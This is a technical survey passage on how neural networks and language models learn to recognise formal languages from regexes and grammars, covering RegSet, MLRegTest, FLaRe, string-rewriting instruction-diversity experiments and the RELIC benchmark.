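An experimenter could test this directly by training the same pre-trained ByT5-Large on the same language alone, with only the string as input and no regex. This control would then label the same test strings as the network that received the regex. The control's training data would have to exclude those strings.

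The control has no instruction to misread, so if it also failed after ample training, the likely cause would be the architecture or the training method. If it succeeded, that would show the network can do the counting, and its failure with the regex would need another explanation.

Success would not prove that the network had misread the regex, though. Training on one language can build that language's automaton into a network's weights, but a network given a new regex has to work out the automaton and run it in a single pass. This is harder even if the network knows what every symbol means.

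Training one network on many languages, with an arbitrary label such as "task 7" in place of each regex, would show whether it can store many counting procedures and choose between them. If it could do that for the training languages but still failed on new regexes, the problem would have to be in deriving the procedure from the regex.

The control needs languages with many matching strings. A network could pass on `(aa)*` by memorising its eight matching strings instead of counting, but `(aa|bb)*` and parity have enough to hold some out for the test. Adding `(ab|ba)*`, the star-free counterpart of `(aa|bb)*`, would show how much of any remaining difficulty comes from cyclic counting. If the network learned both languages equally well without a regex but did worse on `(aa|bb)*` with one, the architecture's trouble with counting could not fully explain the result.

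## How the choice of languages and test strings changes the verdict

RegSet's network labels 97.1% of the strings correctly for an average Exploration regex, but the figure might be much lower with other languages or other strings. Two benchmarks, MLRegTest and FLaRe, differ from RegSet in both. Each of their networks was trained on a single language and given no regex, so the results do not test generalisation to unseen instructions, but they help in judging which languages and strings would expose a network that has learned something simpler than the rule.

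### Sampling by class

RegSet samples short regexes over two letters, and most of the resulting languages are small and star-free. In *MLRegTest*, van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues (2024) started instead from 16 known classes of regular languages. They constructed between 30 and 300 languages for each class, 1,800 in total, over alphabets of 4, 16 and 64 letters. A program checked every automaton to make sure its language did not also belong to a simpler class.

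The table gives an example of the kind of rule in eight of the classes, with the mean accuracy over all networks, training sets and test sets.

| Kind of rule | Example | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden substrings | `aa` never occurs | 86.2 |
| Forbidden subsequences | no a comes anywhere after another a | 81.6 |
| Forbidden substrings, ignoring some letters | after deleting everything except a and b, `aa` never occurs | 83.9 |
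| Conditions on substrings | if `aa` occurs, so does `ab` | 85.5 |
| Substring counts up to a threshold | `aa` occurs at least twice | 84.2 |
| Star-free, but in none of the simpler classes | there is an a, and no `bc` after the last a | 88.4 |
| Cyclic counting | the number of a's is even | 77.0 |
| Cyclic counting combined with another rule | the number of a's is even, and `bb` never occurs | 78.1 |

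The two classes with cyclic counting have the lowest scores, as in RegSet. One of the most complex classes has the highest score, which is harder to explain. Van der Poel and colleagues suspect that the 30 languages they chose for it are unusually easy, so even careful sampling by class can misrepresent a class.

They constructed the languages by hand because random generation rarely produces most of these classes. When they generated random automata with up to 20 states and ten letters, an average of 88% belonged to the first class in the table, one of the simplest. Automata with fewer transitions were much less likely to belong to this class, so the figure depends on how the automata are generated.

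Although MLRegTest samples languages by class, only 60 of its 1,800 languages (3%) need cyclic counting, compared with 14% of RegSet's training languages. MLRegTest does add variety among the star-free languages, which it divides into 14 classes with mean accuracies from 81% to 88%. RegSet's analysis treats them as one group.

Van der Poel and colleagues also grouped the classes into five levels, according to the logic needed to define them, with cyclic counting at the top. Accuracy differed significantly between levels for each of the three recurrent networks they tested, but not for the transformer (p = 0.023, with a threshold of 0.005). MLRegTest is therefore weaker evidence than RegSet that cyclic counting is especially hard for transformers.

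The size of a language's minimal DFA was a poor predictor of difficulty, and its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.10. A DFA that checks for an even number of a's needs two states, while the median language in MLRegTest needs 11.

### Border pairs

MLRegTest trained each network on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 strings of 20 to 29 letters, half of which were matches. The smaller training sets are subsets of the larger ones, so comparing them measures only the effect of more data. It then tested every network on four sets of strings, which combine two ranges of length (20 to 29 letters, or 31 to 50) with two ways of choosing strings.

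The random tests draw matches and non-matches separately. The adversarial tests use border pairs, in which one string is in the language, the other is not, and the two differ by a single insertion, deletion or replacement. A shortened example, for the language in which `aa` never occurs, is `bacabd` and `baaabd`. They share five of their six letters, so an overall impression of each string is little help in telling them apart.

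| Network | Short random (%) | Long random (%) | Short border (%) | Long border (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | 94.8 | 85.0 | 71.4 | 66.2 |
| LSTM | 94.7 | 91.1 | 74.8 | 71.3 |
| GRU | 97.6 | 96.6 | 84.5 | 84.6 |
| Transformer | 96.1 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 69.0 |

Averaged over all networks, with each language class weighted equally, accuracy was 94.4% on short random strings, 88.8% on long random strings, 78.1% on short border pairs and 73.4% on long border pairs. Switching from random strings to border pairs lowered accuracy by about 15 points, while switching to longer strings lowered it by only about five. The choice of strings also mattered more than the choice of language, since accuracy on the best and worst language classes differed by only 11 points.

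Cyclic counting was one of two classes in which long random strings were harder than short border pairs. This makes sense for parity, because changing a single letter can flip the answer for any string, so the random test strings are on the border too.

The networks trained only on random strings, so a low score on border pairs may mean that the network cannot learn the rule, or that a simpler rule fit its training strings equally well.

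The ranking of the networks depended on the amount of training data. With 1,000 strings the transformer beat the LSTM by 77.9% to 72.0%, but with 100,000 the LSTM led by 90.1% to 86.7%. The GRU was best at every training-set size, although it had only about 13,000 to 15,000 parameters, compared with about 1.1 million for the transformer. Van der Poel and colleagues chose the settings for each type of network on 32 of the languages and kept them fixed, so the ranking applies to four particular configurations, and other settings might change it.

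### How FLaRe makes its strings

Butoi and colleagues wanted a procedure that would work for almost any language, including non-regular ones. Their benchmark, FLaRe, has 18 languages, seven of them regular. To produce a match, a program picks a length at random from those for which the language has matches, then samples a matching string of that length.

For a regular language, the second step uses the method Snæbjarnarson and colleagues used to set how often a structure occurs. Here the program counts letters, so it adjusts the odds for each letter based on how many are still needed. One calculation covers every length up to 500.

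FLaRe's procedure makes some matches more likely than others of the same length. Before fixing the length, it gives equal probability in each state to every letter that can still lead to a match, and to stopping if the state is accepting. Consider the strings of three letters, a or b, that contain `aa`. MLRegTest's procedure would give `aaa`, `aab` and `baa` a probability of 1/3 each. Under FLaRe's, each letter has a probability of 1/2 before `aa` is complete and 1/3 afterwards, when stopping becomes an option. Once the length is fixed at three, `aaa` and `aab` have a probability of 2/7 each, and `baa` has 3/7 because `aa` is not complete until its final letter.

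The difference is large in long strings. Under MLRegTest's procedure, about 86% of 40-letter matches would complete their first `aa` within the first ten letters. Under FLaRe's, about 86% would not complete it until the last ten. A network that used only the start of a string would therefore recognise most of MLRegTest's matches but few of FLaRe's.

To make a non-match, FLaRe draws a random string half of the time and edits a matching string the other half. It discards any result that matches and tries again. Before these discards, half of the edited strings have one edit, a quarter have two, and so on.

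Requiring half of the strings to be matches also changes the task. In a uniform sample of long strings, almost none match `(ab)*`, and changing a letter hardly ever changes a label. In FLaRe, half of the examples match, and changing any letter of a match makes it a non-match. Butoi and colleagues point out that this turns `(ab)*` from a low-sensitivity language into a high-sensitivity one. FLaRe's training set for `(ab)*` contains about 5,000 matches, but only 21 different matches exist within the 40-letter limit. MLRegTest could not include this language because its tests need thousands of different matches of each length.

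### A score of 93% without following the rule

One of FLaRe's languages shows how much depends on the non-matches. Its strings describe moves around a circle with five positions, numbered 0 to 4, starting at 0. The symbol `>` is a step right, `<` a step left and `=` no move, and a digit at the end gives the final position. `>><>2` is in the language because the moves lead to positions 1, 2, 1 and 2. `>><>3` differs from it by only one symbol but is not in the language.

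A network could check only the format, accepting any sequence of moves followed by a single digit. About one in 11,000 random ten-symbol strings has this format, so the network would reject nearly all random non-matches without tracking the moves. It would wrongly accept strings such as `>><>3`, which has the right format but the wrong digit. The way FLaRe edits matching strings determines the network's expected score on long strings.

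| Non-matches in the test | Expected accuracy of the format check |
|---|---|
| All random | nearly 100% |
| FLaRe's mixture of random and edited strings | about 93% |
| All exactly one edit away from a match | about 76% |
| All with the right format and the wrong digit | 50% |

Butoi and colleagues' best networks scored 93.4% with all three architectures. The worst errors were on non-matches with the right format but the wrong digit. The networks had probably learned little more than the format. Larger networks, more edited strings and more training data did not solve the problem.

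Recurrent networks can do the counting, so this result must have another cause. In 2023, Delétang and colleagues trained simple RNNs and LSTMs on a related task, in which the network read the moves and had to produce the final position, and both did so with perfect accuracy. That version has no format to check, so a network gains nothing by learning to check it.

### FLaRe's results

The FLaRe results given earlier were for the best of 40 networks. This table gives means over ten training runs for all seven regular languages, using whichever training objective gave the highest mean. The networks were again trained on strings of at most 40 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500.

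| Language | Transformer (%) | Simple RNN (%) | LSTM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter is `a` | 98 | 80 | 94 |
| Even number of changes between `a` and `b` | 99 | 60 | 83 |
| `(ab)*` | 72 | 97 | 97 |
| Two kinds of brackets, up to three deep | 70 | 95 | 91 |
| Moves around a circle | 84 | 93 | 90 |
| Sums modulo 5 with their answers | 69 | 100 | 98 |
| Odd number of a's | 56 | 71 | 90 |

The transformer has the highest mean only on the first two languages, and both recurrent networks do better on the rest.

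Averaging can obscure large differences between training runs. The simple RNN averaged 60% on the second language, but its best network scored 100% and most of the others stayed near chance. The best score shows that the architecture can learn the language, while the mean reflects how reliably training achieves this. Judged by their best networks, simple RNNs solved every regular language except the one describing moves around a circle. No architecture reached a perfect score on any of the 11 non-regular languages except the one containing the strings with more 1s than 0s.

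Length had a much larger effect in FLaRe than in MLRegTest. One transformer trained on the bracket language labelled 96.8% of new strings correctly at the training lengths, but only 58.5% in the test with strings of up to 500 symbols. MLRegTest's longest test strings have 50 letters, less than twice the length of its longest training strings. Its finding that border pairs lower accuracy more than length does might not hold for strings as long as FLaRe's.

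The training signal also mattered, at least for the transformer on parity. With one label per string, the transformer that did best in validation classified 60% of new strings correctly, even at the training lengths. Another, which was also trained to predict which symbols could come next after each letter, got 95%. In the parity language either letter can always follow, so the extra task amounts to deciding at every position whether the string could end there, which gives the network a label for every prefix of a matching string as well as for the whole string. The benefit did not extend to long strings, where this network scored 56%, and no extra task helped consistently across all 18 languages. RegSet's network received only one label per string.

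### What an accuracy figure means

RegSet's mean accuracy estimates how well the network would do on another short regex from the same list, with strings that are often easy to reject. MLRegTest's overall figures weight each class equally, whether it has 30 languages or 300. They are useful for comparing networks across many kinds of rule, but they do not estimate performance on a typical regular language, because there is no reason to think the sampled languages are typical.

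The test strings determine what counts as a poor score. On border pairs, a network that cannot tell the two strings apart gives them the same answer and scores 50%. If A is the accuracy, the share of pairs in which both answers are right is at least

`2A − 1`

The transformer's 75.8% on short border pairs therefore guarantees only that it got both strings right in about 52% of the pairs. If it never got both wrong, it gave the same answer to both strings in the other 48%.

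In FLaRe, a network that accepted every match and every edited non-match but rejected the random strings would score at least 75% on average. A network can therefore score 75%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, without being able to detect a small error. The same score on border pairs would be evidence that it can often detect one.

### Border pairs for RegSet

Adding border pairs to RegSet would be simple. For each test regex, a program could take the matching strings, make every possible one-character edit to each, and use the minimal DFA to find the edited strings that do not match. Every language has at least one border pair, except the empty language and the language of all strings.

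The pairs would remove the length shortcut in small languages. For `a|ba`, the rule that accepts every string of up to three letters would score exactly 50% instead of about 88%, because every string one edit away from `a` or `ba` has at most three letters.

RegSet's network might do much better on border pairs than the transformers in MLRegTest, since it is about a thousand times larger and was pre-trained. It would be worth testing it after training on random strings and again after training that included border pairs. If only the second network did well, the first one's errors would be due to its training strings rather than to the difficulty of the regexes.

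Sampling by class would be harder to carry over to RegSet. Over two letters, "`aa` never occurs" can be written with five operators, as `(b|ab)*(a|ε)`, but over 64 letters the regex would need dozens of unions. Van der Poel and colleagues avoided this by using an extended notation with a term for "contains this substring". For RegSet, an experimenter could keep the two letters, allow more than six operators, and choose the class before the regex. They could then leave a whole class out of training and test the network on it.

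## How many training instructions are needed: the string-rewriting experiments

Every RegSet score so far comes from a network trained on 1,000 regexes. A network might fail on new regexes only because 1,000 is too few. Zhang, Wang and Charton varied the number of training instructions, using instructions even simpler than regexes, in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024). They extended the work in two later papers, *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024) and *Only-IF* (2024).

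### Replacing part of a string

The instruction is a rule `x → y` and the data is a string. The network has to replace the first occurrence of x with y and copy the rest. Under the rule `iss → art`, `mississippi` becomes `martissippi`, and the second `iss` stays as it is. `canada` does not contain `iss`, so the correct output is `canada`. Zhang and colleagues call this case a no-op.

The task comes from Markov algorithms, which are ordered lists of such rules. The algorithm applies the first rule that fits, returns to the top of the list, and repeats until it applies a stop rule or no rule fits. Markov algorithms can express any computation, but the experiments test only a single replacement, so a good score is little evidence that a network could run a whole algorithm.

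Zhang and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 transformer from scratch, with six layers and roughly five million parameters. They fixed the training set at a million examples and divided it in different ways:

`number of rules × examples per rule = 1,000,000`

They then tested each network on 100,000 examples with rules that were not in its training set. In the standard setting, strings have 50 letters and patterns have 20. There are about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> possible patterns of that length, so even 100,000 training rules cover almost none of them.

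| Training rules | Examples per rule | Generalises to unseen rules? |
|---|---|---|
| fewer than 300 | more than 3,300 | never |
| about 400 | about 2,500 | accuracy rises sharply |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | reliably |
| 100,000 | 10 | reliably |

The position of the step is less certain than it looks in the table. Zhang and colleagues put it at about 400 rules in one passage and at 500 in others, and they report no repeated training runs.

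The network may also learn more gradually than the step suggests, because steady improvement on single letters can look like a jump if an answer counts only when every letter is right. If errors are independent, a network that gets 90% of the letters right produces a perfect 50-letter output 0.5% of the time, while one that gets 99% right does so 61% of the time.

In another experiment, 10% to 50% of the examples were no-ops. Networks trained on few rules always copied the input, so they got every no-op right and every real replacement wrong. Zhang and colleagues scored the two cases separately, which kept this shortcut from inflating the result. Networks again needed about 400 training rules to handle real replacements, and the share of no-ops made little difference.

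The number of rules needed also depends on the strings. Zhang and colleagues varied how often x occurred in the training strings, and tested on strings where it occurred 1 to 20 times. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Occurrences of x in training | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 41 | 71 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 71 | 88 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 59 | 84 |
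| 20 | 0 | 7 | 28 | 73 |
| 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 0 | 62 | 94 | 94 |

With 1,000 rules, accuracy ranges from 28% to 94% depending only on the strings. The papers do not give the lengths used in this experiment. The standard lengths cannot apply, because 20 separate copies of a 20-letter pattern would need 400 letters.

### Restricted kinds of rule

Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on rules in which both patterns obey a restriction. A number k sets how strong the restriction is.

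- In repeated patterns, each letter occurs k times in a row, as in `aaabbbccc` for k = 3.
- In periodic patterns, a block occurs k times, as in `abcabc` for k = 2.
- In mirrored patterns, a block occurs k times and every second copy is reversed, as in `abccbaabc` for k = 3.

The patterns had 60 letters, so with k = 6 only ten of them can vary freely.

Networks trained on one kind of pattern with a large k could apply new rules with the same k. Their accuracy was zero on rules with a smaller k or with no restriction. Training on both repeated and periodic rules did not help. When the training set combined all three kinds, with k from 3 to 6, the networks generalised to smaller k and to unrestricted rules. This required more than 500 rules, and accuracy was high with 5,000.

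Restricting the training patterns probably allows a shortcut. For example, a network trained only on repeated patterns with k = 3 can read one letter and write it three times, without learning to copy letters one by one. Shortcuts do not explain why training on two kinds of pattern fails and training on three succeeds, since a network could learn a separate shortcut for each of the three. Zhang and colleagues do not report results for mirrored patterns mixed with only one other kind, so the mirrored patterns may matter more than the number of kinds.

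### Uneven training sets

Most real collections of instructions have a few common tasks and many rare ones. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues distributed the million examples over the rules according to a power law. The unevenness hardly affected accuracy with 10,000 or 100,000 rules, but with 1,000 rules, accuracy fell steeply once the distribution became too uneven.

Their explanation is that a rule with less than 0.1% of the examples contributes little to training, so the network effectively trains on fewer than 500 rules. But 0.1% of a million is 1,000 examples, and networks also generalised when they had 100,000 rules with ten examples each, so rarity alone does not make a rule useless. The harm may come from the common rules instead, because a network that memorises a few very frequent ones already gets most of its training examples right.

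### Pre-trained models

Language models learn to replace strings during pre-training, so Zhang and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 a harder task. The model had to replace a word with another word encrypted by a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. For example, if the instruction is to replace "cat" with "dog" and shift by three, "the cat sleeps" becomes "the grj sleeps".

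The model was fine-tuned on 40,000 sentences, 40% of them no-ops (inputs the rule leaves unchanged), and tested with words from a separate dictionary. With few rules, it again solved only the no-ops. With more rules, it also learned the encrypted replacement. At 9,000 rules, halving the training set hurt performance only when the reduction was uneven.

Zhang and colleagues found the same trend when they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 50,000 examples of algebraic rules. The model had to apply a rule such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b) inside a longer expression. With the number of examples fixed, training on more rules improved accuracy on unseen rules. Both experiments suggest that the effect extends to pre-trained models, but neither supports a threshold of 400, because the tasks, models and training budgets differ.

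### From string rewriting to code

In the first follow-up, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two code-writing models on 20,000 items each. The baseline used only programming tasks from the OSS-Instruct dataset. The other runs replaced some of these with general instructions from Alpaca, a dataset of varied everyday requests. The scores are the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt, averaged over the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP and a stricter version of each.

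| General instructions among the 20,000 | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | CodeQwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.2 | 65.4 |
| 1,000 | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| 2,000 | 67.2 | 68.1 |
| 3,000 | 66.2 | 67.9 |
| 4,000 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| 5,000 | 64.5 | 66.9 |

The results for 4,000 general instructions are identical for both models on every benchmark, which is probably a copying error. The best mixtures gain about three points. With 75,000 items, the best mixture scored 68.4 against 66.4 for code alone, but another mixture scored only 65.9.

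These gains are small, and Zhang and colleagues identified the best mixtures using the same benchmarks they report. DeepSeek-Coder's gain comes almost entirely from HumanEval and its stricter version, while its score on the ordinary MBPP fell from 75.7 to 75.4. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the rise from 62.2% to 68.3% means the model solved ten more problems.

The code experiment also tests a different claim from the main string experiment, which increased the number of rules but not the kinds of rule. In OSS-Instruct, nearly every item presumably has its own instruction already, so adding Alpaca changes the kinds of instruction much more than their number. The most similar string experiment is the one that mixed restricted patterns, but its networks failed completely without the mixture, whereas the code models did well without Alpaca. The result is modest evidence that some variety helps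 a specialised model, but it is not evidence for or against the threshold.

In *Only-IF*, variety had a larger effect on a general-purpose model. Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on 20,000 items of mathematics, code and logic, averaged 39.1 across a range of benchmarks. Replacing half the items with general instructions raised the average to 44.9. Most of the gain came from a test of instruction following, where the score rose from 25.3 to 43.9. Without that test, the average rose only from 47.3 to 49.0.

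### More rules, or fewer examples of each?

Adding rules also reduces the number of examples per rule when the total number of training examples is fixed. A network may generalise because it has trained on more rules, or because it has too few examples of each to memorise them. Zhang and colleagues' design cannot separate these explanations.

In related experiments on in-context learning, the network receives no instruction and has to infer the task from examples in its input. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift in all its settings, from memorising the training tasks to solving new ones as the number of training tasks grows.

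In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) then varied the number of tasks and the data per task separately. They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by random processes, with each process counting as one task. Three common tasks made up 90% of the training data, and up to 1,024 rare ones shared the rest. With the standard network, the shift came at about 150 rare tasks. When they kept the amount of data per rare task constant, the network still relied on memorised tasks at 256 rare tasks, the most they could test this way. They concluded that the shift happens because each rare task gets less data as the number of rare tasks grows. The shift also depended on network size, coming at about 30 rare tasks for the narrowest network and about 390 for the widest.

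An earlier experiment suggests that the number of tasks also matters in its own right. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for their main network. More data per task pushed the network towards memorising below the threshold, but improved its performance on new tasks above it. The two results are compatible if 256 tasks was below the threshold in the 2026 experiment. The string-rewriting experiments lack a control that increases the number of rules while keeping the number of examples per rule fixed at, say, 1,000.

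### Covering the building blocks

The number of training tasks is also a poor guide if they leave out something essential. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, studied tasks made of T steps with D options at each step, which gives D<sup>T</sup> possible tasks. They proved that a suitable learner needs only about

`D × ln(100 × D × T)`

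randomly chosen training tasks, given enough examples of each. The formula has a simple explanation. After n random tasks, the chance that a particular option has never occurred at a particular step is at most e<sup>−n/D</sup>. There are D × T combinations of option and step, so with this n the chance that any of them is missing is at most 1%.

Their transformers had to compute the parity of a few secret positions in a string of bits, inferring the positions from examples. With 15 bits, training on about 122 tasks gave over 95% accuracy on new ones, whether there were 455 possible tasks or 6,435. The networks wrote out the running parity after each secret position, and without these steps they stayed close to chance however many tasks they trained on.

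The effect of leaving out tasks depended on which ones were left out. With ten bits and three secret positions there are 120 tasks. Networks trained without the eight tasks that use both position 4 and position 6 still scored 96.2% on those tasks. Networks trained without the 20 tasks that have 5 as the middle position scored 45.6% on those, no better than guessing. Their training set still had 100 tasks, including some with 5 as the first or last position.

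*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) describes a similar gap in a network that infers the meanings of made-up words from examples. The network could learn a word for "repeat n times" only when n was between 2 and 8, and its accuracy fell as n rose. When the researchers left rules of length four out of training, the network could not reliably apply them. These findings support the conclusion drawn from the restricted patterns that training on many rules does not make up for leaving out one kind.

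### What one training size can show

Finlayson and colleagues did not publish the scores behind their choice of 1,000 regexes with 20 strings each, or say which other divisions of the 20,000 examples they tried. Comparing divisions of a fixed total can identify the best one, but it cannot show how much adding examples would help.

A network's score at one training-set size is not enough to identify why it fails. Suppose that two hypothetical networks both pass 65.6% of new Hard regexes after training on 1,000, as the real network does. With 4,000 training regexes, the first passes 95% and the second 66%. The first had too few instructions, while the second has some other problem, such as an unsuitable architecture or training method. The parity networks that wrote no intermediate steps are a real example of the second kind, since training on more tasks did not help them.

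The same doubt applies to the Exploration-trained network, which passes only 23.4% of the Hard regexes. If such regexes are as rare in its training set as in the Exploration test (16 in 500), it trained on about 32 of them and may have failed because it had too few relevant examples.

It would be wrong to conclude from the string-rewriting threshold that 1,000 regexes are enough. The two experiments differ in too many ways.

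| | String rewriting | RegSet |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | one replacement | up to six combined operators |
| Training examples | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Network | about 5 million parameters, not pre-trained | 1.2 billion parameters, pre-trained |
| Answer | a whole string | true or false |
| Score from guessing | almost 0% | about 50% on balanced labels |

String rewriting and regex matching differ most in their instructions. Every replacement rule uses the same procedure with different letters, so a network that can find one pattern and copy another can apply them all. A new regex may combine its operators in a new way and so require a different procedure. This suggests that regex matching needs more training instructions, though pre-training and the task's simpler answer could reduce the number. Thresholds also change with the size of the network, as Yan and colleagues and Raventós and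 colleagues both found.

RegSet needs its own curve of performance against the number of training regexes. An experimenter could train the same network on 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 regexes with 20 strings each, and test every version on the same new regexes. Repeating the series with a fixed total of 20,000 strings would show whether extra regexes still help when each has fewer strings. Results for star-free and other languages should be plotted separately, because the average could rise even if performance on regexes that need cyclic counting doesn't improve.

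## General-purpose language models given a new grammar in the prompt

RegSet's network had to learn what the three operators meant from its training regexes. A general-purpose language model can attempt the same kind of task without this training, because a user can put the rule and the string in the prompt. In 2022, GPT-3 still performed at chance on RegSet.

In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) test newer models on context-free grammars, which are richer than regular expressions and can describe nested structures like those in programming languages. They credit RegSet as the first work to treat language recognition as a formal analogue of instruction following.

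### From regexes to context-free grammars

No regex matches exactly the strings that have some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A DFA for this language would need a different state for each possible number of a's, but it can have only a fixed number of states. A context-free grammar can describe the language because its rules can be recursive.

A grammar has a start symbol, S, and a list of rules for replacing symbols. In RELIC, lexical rules replace a symbol with a letter, and non-lexical rules replace a symbol with two other symbols. The example uses five rules: `S → A B`, `S → A C`, `C → S B`, `A → a` and `B → b`.

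To produce `aabb`, S becomes `A C`, then C becomes `S B`, and the new S becomes `A B`. This gives `A A B B`, which the lexical rules turn into `aabb`. With rules of these two kinds, a string of n letters takes n − 1 non-lexical steps and n lexical ones, so a string of 50 letters takes 99 steps.

Checking a string is harder than producing one, because the grammar does not show which rules to use or where to divide the string. The standard method, the CYK algorithm, works out which symbols can produce each stretch of the string, starting with single letters. A longer stretch can come from a symbol A if there is a rule `A → B C` and the stretch splits into a part that B can produce and a part that C can produce. For a string of n letters, the number of splits to consider is

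`(n³ − n) / 6`

which is 20 for five letters, 560 for 15 and 20,825 for 50. A DFA reads a string of 50 letters in 50 steps.

### RELIC's grammars and strings

Petty and colleagues measured the size of a grammar by its numbers of letters, other symbols, lexical rules and non-lexical rules, none of which could exceed 500. They generated about 1,000 random grammars and kept the 200 for which these four numbers were least correlated. This avoids much of the overlap between properties that complicates RegSet's results, though some correlation is unavoidable because every letter needs at least one lexical rule.

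The target for each grammar was ten matching and ten non-matching strings of every length from 1 to 50. Matching strings were generated by starting from the start symbol S and choosing at random among the rules that apply. Non-matching strings were generated by drawing random letters and discarding any string that matched. Some grammars cannot produce ten strings of every length, but most reached over 90% of the planned 1,000.

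The start symbol in RELIC grammars has no lexical rules, so every one-letter string is a non-match. The longer non-matches are random strings, so many probably contain several errors. MLRegTest's results suggest that strings one edit away from a match would be harder to reject.

The prompt describes the task and gives the whole grammar and one string. It includes no labelled example strings, and Petty and colleagues advise against adding any. A model could learn from such examples that matching and non-matching strings tend to contain different letter sequences, and then score well without applying the grammar.

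A random grammar of this kind is almost certainly new to the model. Petty and colleagues prove that with n symbols and t letters there are at least

`2^(n³ + nt − 2n)`

different grammars. With ten of each, that is more than 10<sup>325</sup>. Many of these grammars describe the same language, and RELIC cannot filter out duplicates as RegSet does, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of context-free grammars whether they are equivalent.

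### Scores from spring 2025

Petty and colleagues ran the OpenAI models between 14 April and 1 May 2025, at a cost of about $15,000. They also tested three small open-weight models. The accuracy figures give equal weight to matches and non-matches, so chance accuracy is 50%.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4 | 70.1 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 63.4 | 57.5 |
| o4-mini | 59.2 | 58.1 |
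| gpt-4.1-nano | 54.1 | 44.4 |
| gpt-4.1 | 53.9 | 48.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 48.8 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.7 | 34.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.9 | 29.6 |

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the two labels, so a model that nearly always gives the same answer scores low. On a balanced test, always answering "yes" gives an accuracy of 50% and a macro F1 of 33. The three open-weight models score close to that level.

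Several of the OpenAI models also favoured one answer. gpt-4.1-nano answered "yes" to nearly every 50-letter string, while gpt-4.1 answered "no" to most strings of any length. This bias may be why gpt-4.1 scored lower than the smaller gpt-4.1-mini.

Accuracy fell as grammars grew. Some models did well on small grammars, but all were at or below chance as the number of non-lexical rules approached 500. For o3, the correlation between macro F1 and the logarithm of this number was −0.75, compared with −0.12 for the number of letters. This fits the task, because non-lexical rules determine how many ways there are to build a string.

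Accuracy also fell with string length, most steeply somewhere between 5 and 15 letters, depending on the model. o3's average of 70.4% would therefore have been much higher if RELIC had included only small grammars and short strings.

### Applying the rules or guessing

In their written reasoning, the models often followed a correct method. For example, when gpt-4.1-mini had to check a five-letter string, it tried the possible ways to split the string, applied the same rule three times in a row and found a complete derivation.

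Other answers were correct by luck. The small DeepSeek model once rejected a string because it did not contain the letter `t27`. The string did not match, but `t27` was not in the grammar, so its absence was no reason to reject the string.

To measure how often models guessed, Petty and colleagues asked GPT-5 to classify the answers of the three gpt-4.1 models. An answer counted as rule-based only if it contained a full derivation or a rigorous argument that none exists. GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human judges on 83% of 62 test cases. The share of rule-based answers peaked at short lengths, then fell quickly as the models began to guess, for example, that a long string probably matches.

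The amount of text the models produced changed in a similar way. A correct method needs more steps as strings get longer, but output peaked at around 10% of the permitted length and then declined. OpenAI does not publish the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but it reports how much they write, and the output of both followed the same pattern. Petty and colleagues infer that these models also start to guess, and call this "quiet quitting".

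The inference is convincing for strings of moderate length. A 15-letter string has 560 splits, which a reasoning model has enough tokens to check. The inference is weaker for the longest strings. A 50-letter string has 20,825 splits, and writing five tokens for each would take more than 100,000 tokens, about the most o3 can write in one answer. A search could skip many of the splits, but a model that stops early on such a string may do so because it is unable to finish.

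Output length is also better evidence of giving up for matching strings than for non-matching ones. A model can sometimes prove a non-match in one line, for example if the string's first letter cannot begin any string in the language, but to prove a match it has to find the whole derivation. A separate curve for matching strings would therefore be a stronger test.

### Fine-tuning and a change of framing

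The small models might have failed because they did not understand the task from a single prompt. Petty and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning both Gemma 3 models on RELIC prompts with the correct answers. They used 100 of the grammars, kept 20% of the data for validation and repeated the training with five random seeds. Accuracy did not change significantly for either model.

They conclude that misunderstanding the prompt was not the main problem. The experiment does not rule out that fine-tuning could teach the skill. Training included at most 100 grammars, compared with RegSet's 1,000 regexes and the 400 or so rules at which networks began to generalise in the string-rewriting experiments. Gemma 3 was also trained only on final answers, and Petty and colleagues suggest that training on full derivations might work better.

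It is also unclear whether the validation data had new grammars or only new strings for the training grammars. If it had only new strings, the result would be more striking, because the models would have failed to learn even the tasks they were trained on.

In the first version of their paper, subtitled "Evaluating Compositional Instruction Following via Language Recognition" (June 2025), Petty and colleagues treated the benchmark task as a proxy for instruction following in general. In the 2026 revision, they treat it as a proxy for general reasoning and focus much more on how models allocate effort. The accuracy figures are the same in both versions. The new framing fits the results better, because in many failures the model correctly described a method but did not carry it out.

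The revised version also compares RELIC with other benchmarks. For each model, Petty and colleagues found the longest strings on which its accuracy was still reliably above its minimum, which for most models was chance. Models that could handle longer strings tended to score higher on IFEval, which tests checkable requests such as avoiding commas, but also on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

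### When the model has to infer the rule

*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* gives models no rule, only examples of how randomly generated DFAs with three states and three letters behave. The results are from 2025 and include the 7 August version of GPT-5.

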